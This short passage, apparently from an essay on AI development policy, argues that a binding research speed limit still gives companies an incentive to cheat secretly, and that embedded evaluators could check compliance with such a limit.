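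Even a binding speed limit would leave each company with a reason to cheat. If all of them obeyed it, their relative positions would stay the same, so a company could still improve its chance of winning by secretly doing more research. Embedded evaluators can do little to slow a race in which every company is free to speed up, but they could check whether each company was obeying a binding limit.
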